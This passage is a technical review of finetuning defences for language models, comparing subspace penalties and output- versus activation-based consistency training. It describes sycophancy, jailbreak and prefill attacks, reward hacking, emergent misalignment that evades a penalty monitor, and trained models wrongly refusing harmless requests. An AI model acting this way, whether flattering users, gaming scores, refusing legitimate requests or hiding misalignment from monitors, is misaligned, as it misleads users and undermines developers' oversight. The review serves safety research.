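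A penalty on the most sensitive directions would resemble an output penalty, which already weights each hidden-state change by its effect on the predictions. Exempting the directions that the final matrix uses would do nearly the opposite. The model could then change its choice of words, which helps with a new task like OpSwap, but a late change could also turn "Sorry" into "Sure". Some indirect evidence favours acting away from the output. Blocking features at the last layer worked much less well than at layer 20, although for the last layer the researchers had to use an autoencoder trained on a slightly different model.

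### Other routes to the same behaviour

A subspace penalty leaves nearly all directions free, so training may still produce the unwanted behaviour through them. This was clearest in the blocking experiments, where the penalty suppressed misalignment for one pass through the data, but misalignment gradually returned with further passes, even at high penalty strengths. One model trained for two passes at λ = 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features had not returned, and a developer monitoring only the penalty would have missed the misalignment.

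Misalignment returned even when the researchers froze the layers above the penalty, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. They then replaced the relapsed model's layer-20 hidden state with the original model's for every token it generated. This eliminated misaligned answers without increasing incoherence. The cause was therefore already present in the hidden state at layer 20, in directions that the 20 features did not cover.

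A new search on the relapsed model found other features that could steer its behaviour, though they averaged 14% in the steering tests, compared with 24% for the original set. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during longer training but did not eliminate it.

Protecting more directions makes the method more like a penalty on the whole hidden state, which also makes the finetuning task harder to learn. Larger feature sets did tend to weaken in-domain learning. The replacement experiment suggests that holding the entire layer-20 state fixed would have blocked these routes, but it did not test whether the model could still give the bad financial advice. An output penalty leaves no such route open on its anchor data, because any change that leads to a misaligned answer must change the probabilities of that answer's tokens.

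The extra passes may matter less in practice, since many finetuning runs make only one or a few passes over the data. The data were also an unusually hard test because they rewarded harmful advice at every step. When the data are mostly harmless, as in the refusal experiments, the model is under much less pressure to find another route.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

A more basic objection is that there may be no separate set of safety directions to protect. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models, mostly by examining their weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and used a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the difference, which several defences treat as the safety subspace.

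They then finetuned the safety-trained models on either mathematics or harmful answers. About the same share of the weight change lay in the supposed safety subspace in both cases. Keeping only the part of the change in that subspace improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large random part did, and it also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect, whatever the training data.

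In another test, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. On Qwen2.5-7B, finetuning raised mathematical accuracy from 74% to 81% and the average harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the researchers removed the part of such weight changes that lay in the safety subspace, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together across the models. The main directions of harmful weight changes also overlapped more with those of useful changes than with those of safety training.

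Ponkshe and colleagues extended the argument to hidden states. They took 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful prompts, and compared the main directions of variation in the hidden states the prompts produced. The directions for the two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. They concluded that safety is entangled with general learning, and that defences based on linear subspaces cannot suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness.

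The evidence on hidden states does not support such a broad conclusion. Two sets of hidden states can share their main directions of variation and still differ clearly along a minor one. Suppose the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts both spread over about 10 units along one axis, but on a second axis every harmful prompt is at +1 and every harmless prompt is at −1. Their main directions overlap perfectly, yet the second axis separates the two sets without error. Comparing principal components can miss this axis, but taking the difference of means can find it.

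The results of Du and colleagues suggest that how much useful learning a penalty prevents depends on whether it protects a subspace of the weights or of the hidden states. They also tested Safe LoRA, which projects weight changes onto a subspace derived from safety training. On Llama 2, Safe LoRA reduced the success rate of attacks from 61.2% to 42.6%, but reasoning accuracy fell from 66.0% to 57.2%, much as Ponkshe and colleagues would predict. The light penalty on the refusal direction reduced the attack success rate to 28.8% and left accuracy at 66.2%. A stronger penalty did slow learning, so the refusal direction is still somewhat entangled with useful learning, and refusal is only one part of safety.

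## Training a model to match its own unmanipulated behaviour, by outputs or by activations

Some unwanted behaviour appears only when a prompt contains something that should make no difference. For example, a model that normally answers an arithmetic question correctly may endorse a wrong answer if the user seems to prefer it, and one that refuses a dangerous request may comply when the request is part of a role-play. Consistency training tries to remove this sensitivity by teaching a model to treat the manipulated prompt as it treats the plain version.

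A developer can train the model to match either the original model's outputs or its hidden states on the plain prompt, while keeping the prompts and the desired behaviour the same. This makes the comparison useful, because the two versions differ mainly in where the penalty is applied.

The setting also differs from a penalty added to another task because matching is the whole objective. The two prompts differ, so the loss, unlike a penalty, usually has a gradient from the first training step. The results therefore show what each kind of matching can teach, but not how well it would hold against an opposing task loss.

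### Matching the answer or the activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares output-based and activation-based consistency training on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The output version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier. The original model answers each plain prompt, and the developer then finetunes it for one pass to give the same answer y to the manipulated prompt:

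BCT loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | manipulated prompt, earlier answer tokens)

This is ordinary cross-entropy on sampled answers. As with sampled anchor answers, it amounts to a KL penalty only on average over many samples. With one sample per prompt, the model also learns the wording of that particular answer.

The activation version, activation consistency training (ACT), uses no answers at all. It compares the residual streams while the models read the two prompts:

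ACT loss = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(manipulated) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the original weights, and only h receives a gradient. Matching every token position made training diverge, so Irpan and colleagues used only the longest run of final tokens that the two prompts share. If the user's opinion comes before the question, the shared tokens are the question. Their hidden states still differ between the prompts because attention carries information forward from the opinion, and ACT trains the model to keep that information from changing them. If the manipulation comes at the end of the prompt, the two prompts share almost no final tokens, though ACT still gave some protection against such jailbreaks.

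The researchers gave the ACT loss a weight of 10⁻⁴, compared with 1 for BCT, because even small gradients from activations could change behaviour a lot. Their optimiser, a version of Adam, rescales gradients, so the weight has little effect when ACT is the only loss but matters when a developer adds the two losses together.

### Patching as a test of perfect matching

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They used activation patching, which replaces the hidden states in one run of a model with those recorded from another. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's hidden states on plain multiple-choice questions and inserted them while the model processed versions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They stopped patching when the model began to answer. This imitates a model whose activations over the whole prompt perfectly match those on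 the plain question.

The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time with every layer patched, 65% with only layer 20 patched and 49% with no patching. Matching activations at every layer can therefore remove most of the sycophancy, and works much better than matching them at one. The researchers attribute the remaining 14% to factual mistakes or to the model attending to the user's suggestion after patching stopped.

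After training with ACT, the same model avoided sycophancy 64% of the time, an improvement about two-fifths as large as the one from full patching. This may be partly because ACT matches hidden states only on the shared final tokens, so the hidden states of the user's suggestion can still influence the answer.

### Similar results on sycophancy

In the main sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained on questions from three reasoning and science datasets and tested on MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, and its accuracy on unmodified questions, both in percent.

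| Model | Avoids sycophancy: untrained | ACT | BCT | Accuracy: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

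On average, ACT and BCT each improved resistance by about 10 points. Neither was consistently better on the Gemma models. On Gemini, ACT had almost no effect on sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

The source of the target answers mattered more than whether training matched outputs or activations. When the researchers finetuned Gemini on answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, which used Gemini's own answers, accuracy was 89.1%. This fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they train on their own answers.

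### A larger difference on jailbreaks

The jailbreak experiment used 830 to 1,330 pairs of prompts for each model. In every pair, the model refused the plain harmful request but answered a disguised version of it. The table gives Gemini's results, averaged over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
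| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. ACT stopped fewer attacks and caused fewer of these refusals. The test included only 191 harmless requests. They were unusually hard to tell from dangerous ones, so a typical user would be wrongly refused far less often.

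Each row shows one point on a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues chose the settings by a score that combined the two, and some milder BCT settings gave smaller gains in safety for a smaller loss of helpfulness. But the choice of settings does not explain the whole gap between BCT and ACT, because ACT did poorly at reducing attacks on Gemini throughout the search.

ACT worked much better on older models. On one test, it cut the attack success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% for Gemma 3 27B. BCT cut the rates to 3.5% and 11.0%, respectively.

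BCT may do better on jailbreaks because it trains the refusal directly, including the first few tokens, which largely determine whether a model complies. ACT changes how the model processes the request, but the model can still attend to the surrounding manipulation while it writes. The manipulation has less opportunity to affect a multiple-choice answer, which can be as short as a single letter. None of the experiments tests this explanation.

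Adding ACT to BCT brought no clear benefit, but the test was weak. The researchers suspect that the BCT gradient dominated because the ACT loss had a very small weight.

### The crossed measurement

ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well, but they appear to teach the model different things. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B with each method. BCT increased the activation distance, and ACT barely lowered the cross-entropy on the sampled answers.

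The two methods therefore changed the model in different ways, although they left it almost equally resistant to sycophancy (74.0% and 73.3%). This is direct evidence that outputs can be close when hidden states are not, as the theory allows. BCT did not penalise the distance between the model's hidden states and their plain-prompt values, and training increased that distance.

The result for ACT is harder to interpret because cross-entropy on a sampled answer depends on its exact wording, while the sycophancy test counts only which option the model chooses. A model could switch to the right option while its probabilities for the rest of the answer hardly changed. A KL divergence measured only on the choice of option might have fallen much more under ACT.

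### Matching attention and feed-forward activations

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two methods that match other parts of the model's computation. Both train LoRA adapters on the attention weights and get their targets by running the plain prompt with the adapter switched off.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares activations inside each feed-forward block, just before the block writes its update to the residual stream. The loss is the cosine distance, averaged over layers and shared tokens. The feed-forward weights stay frozen, so training can match these activations only by changing what attention adds to the residual stream.

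Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares where each attention head looks. For every token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read, so its weights form a probability distribution. If A and B are the distributions on the two prompts and M is their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M)

Unlike KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, even when one distribution gives a token zero probability and the other does not.

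The choice of distance measure made a large difference to MLPCT. On Gemma 3 4B, cosine distance removed 87% of the measured sycophancy, squared distance removed 69%, and squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1 removed 33%. The researchers think that scaling discarded useful information about the vectors' lengths, but cosine distance ignores length too, and the squared distance between scaled vectors is just twice the cosine distance. If the code averaged the squared distance over thousands of coordinates, the weak result may be due to a tiny loss rather than a worse measure.

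Gautam and colleagues measured sycophancy by how much more often a model chose an answer when the user suggested it. The table gives the share of this gap that remained after training, averaged over five models. The last column gives the agreement rate on a separate set of opinion questions, which was 90% before training.

| Method | Gap left, held-out questions | Gap left, MMLU | Agreement on opinion questions |
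|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| AttCT | 2% | 9% | 84% |

The three internal methods nearly eliminated the gap on multiple-choice questions but had only a modest effect on the opinion questions. Models had learned to ignore a suggested answer, but much of their tendency to agree remained.

Gautam and colleagues' poor result for BCT conflicts with the earlier study by Irpan and colleagues. In the newer study, BCT did not reduce the gap on MMLU for Gemma 3 4B (0.520 before and 0.524 after), yet Irpan and colleagues found that it worked as well as ACT on the same model. It also failed to reduce jailbreaks on Gemma 3 27B, where the earlier study had found a large effect. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Gautam and colleagues report searches over settings only for their two new methods, and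 they kept the learning rate fixed in those searches. The learning rate in their BCT runs may have been too low, so their table is not good evidence that matching activations is better in general.

AttCT lowered the average attack success rate on one jailbreak test from 35% to 27%, but raised the rate for Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27%. The paper's jailbreak figures for ACT are unreliable because they are identical to BCT's, and a caption says that the researchers did not test ACT on jailbreaks.

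### When the manipulation comes after the prompt

In a prefill attack, an attacker writes the start of the model's answer so that it agrees to a harmful request, then lets the model continue. Matching activations on the prompt cannot train the model to resist this attack. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so the prompt's hidden states are the same whether or not a prefilled answer follows. The loss therefore starts at zero and provides no training signal.

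Gautam and colleagues measured how much prefilling raised compliance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT, 46 after AttCT and 0 after BCT. MLPCT reduced it to 0 only when combined with BCT.

The researchers used a different form of BCT for this test. After every token of the prefilled text, they trained the model to match the original model's probabilities for the first token of an answer. At each point, the model learned to continue as though it had not yet begun to comply. They also trained it on some refusals, so the result does not isolate the effect of matching.

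The activation losses failed because of which tokens they compare. A developer could pull the hidden states along the prefilled text towards the state at the end of the plain prompt, as BCT did with the output probabilities. The researchers did not test this.

A loss of exactly zero should also leave a model unchanged, but ACT raised the effect of prefilling on Gemma 3 27B from 36 to 80 points and lowered Llama's MMLU score from 59.4% to 50.6%. One possible cause is rounding error, which an optimiser such as Adam can magnify into full-sized training steps. Developers should check that an activation loss is not trivially zero before training with it.

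### Long conversations and assumed identities

Internal matching also failed on what Gautam and colleagues call adversarial frustration. Some Gemma models begin to write text that resembles distress after a user repeatedly rejects their answers. The researchers rejected 20 answers in a row from Gemma 3 27B, and an automated judge rated the emotional tone of each reply from 0 to 10. The table shows how often the final reply scored 5 or more.

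| Training | General requests | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| AttCT | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| MLPCT | 88.8% | 94.7% |

BCT eliminated the behaviour, while the internal methods made it more common on general requests. Some of that increase may come from finetuning itself, because finetuning on ordinary instructions also raised the rate. On puzzles, the internal methods made little difference to the final replies, though the average score over the whole conversation rose from 4.5 to between 5.3 and 6.1.

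The researchers give two reasons for the failure. First, the shared stretch of text included the model's last answer and the user's rejection, but the plain prompt contained only the original question, so most of those tokens had no proper counterpart to match. Second, the losses treated all coordinates alike, although a few directions may control the behaviour. The first reason is more convincing, because ACT also treats all coordinates alike on sycophancy, where it works.

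BCT's task was easier because its target was a calm answer to the original question. In some cases another model had rewritten that answer to suit the conversation, which makes the training closer to ordinary supervised finetuning than to matching the model's own behaviour.

In another test, the researchers put harmless biographical facts about a notorious person in the prompt, which can lead a model to take on that person's identity and views. They trained models on facts about one dictator and tested them on facts about 44 real and fictional people. With 32 facts, the untrained Gemma model adopted harmful identities 93% of the time. ACT reduced this to 39%, AttCT to 49%, and both BCT and MLPCT to zero.

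BCT and MLPCT also stopped the model from adopting harmless identities, such as those of scientists, which it had done 97% of the time before. Users who wanted this kind of role-play would lose it. MLPCT also lowered the judge's alignment score with harmless biographies from 90 to 60, while BCT raised it to 100.

Output training can also spread in unwanted ways. In a related test with five notorious people, the alignment score of the model that had learned calm replies through BCT fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the biographical facts came after the question. The internal methods changed the score by 3 points or less. The researchers suggest that the BCT model had learned to cooperate more readily with whatever the user asked. The paper also reports that this training changed a jailbreak measure from 0.49 to 0.87, but it describes the change as a rise in successful attacks in one place and a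 rise in refusals in another.

BCT worked well on misalignment that depends on a cue in the prompt. The researchers finetuned three models on harmful advice, with a system prompt that described the harmful trait. This technique, called inoculation prompting, makes the trait less likely to appear without that prompt. On one dataset, the models were almost never misaligned without the prompt, but with it restored, 29% to 40% of their answers were misaligned. BCT on at most 200 of each model's own answers, written without the prompt, brought that rate close to zero. Training on the same number of ordinary instructions reduced it much less. The experiment did not include an activation version.

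### Evidence for a shared route inside the model

Gautam and colleagues repeated the crossed measurement with all four losses on Gemma 3 4B. Training with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT also reduced the other two, but training with BCT mainly reduced the BCT loss.

They then averaged the change each method made to the model's activations on the same 300 prompts to get one direction per method. At layer 13, the directions for the three internal methods had average cosines with one another of about 0.75 in the attention outputs and 0.79 in the feed-forward outputs. BCT's direction had a cosine near zero with theirs at that layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 at a later layer. Ordinary instruction training did not produce the shared direction. These results suggest that the internal methods make much the same correction, even though each trains the model to match something different.

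The researchers also took prompts where the original model chose the suggested wrong answer and the ACT-trained model did not. Copying a single activation, the trained model's hidden state at layer 26, into the original model corrected 78% of those answers.

Another of their tests is less informative than it looks. They added each method's direction at an early layer, then subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream later in the model, and the effect disappeared for all four methods. The residual stream is the only path between layers in a transformer, so nearly any early change would give this result.

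The evidence that BCT works through a different direction is also weaker than the evidence for the shared direction. BCT barely reduced sycophancy on this model, so its direction may come from a run in which the model had not learned the correction. The crossed measurement by Irpan and colleagues is better evidence for a difference, because both of their methods worked.

Training with two of the methods in turn, or alternating between them, did not beat the better one alone. But each of these combinations used two internal methods, which probably do similar things. The two studies combined BCT with an internal method only in the Gemini run, which used very unequal weights, and in the prefill test, where BCT alone had already reached 0, so there was nothing left to improve.

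### When the original behaviour is at fault

Matching a model to its own behaviour helps only if that behaviour is good. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only training prompts where the model's answer to the unmanipulated version was safe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that were already faulty. They finetuned open models to show one of four faults, applied consistency training, and measured the fault again. Their version of BCT compared full probability distributions instead of sampled answers, and both BCT and ACT used the shared final tokens, so the comparison between outputs and hidden states is unusually close. The table shows the average change in the fault's frequency, in percentage points, and the number of runs out of 20 in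 which the frequency fell.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 (20 runs) | −48.5 (19 runs) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (19 runs) | −17.5 (19 runs) |
| Relying on a misleading cue in reviews | +9.5 (6 runs) | −13.2 (14 runs) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (2 runs) | +10.0 (7 runs) |

The results depended far more on the type of fault than on whether training matched outputs or activations. Both methods greatly reduced the first two faults, and both made sycophancy worse on average. Their effects went in opposite directions only on the misleading cue, where neither count is far enough from half to rule out chance.

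Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that changes easily with the prompt and strengthens behaviour that is stable. They say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to the plain prompts too. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because their example of a plain prompt just asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

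The effect of consistency training may also depend on whether the starting model was instruction-tuned. In a comparison of Llama models, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in models without instruction tuning and hardly changed it in instruction-tuned ones. The earlier studies used instruction-tuned models, which may be why they saw improvements.

Consistency training may also change faults that the developer did not set out to measure. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. More than four-fifths of those runs used other consistency methods, which finetune a model on its own answers, so the increase may be different for ACT and BCT.
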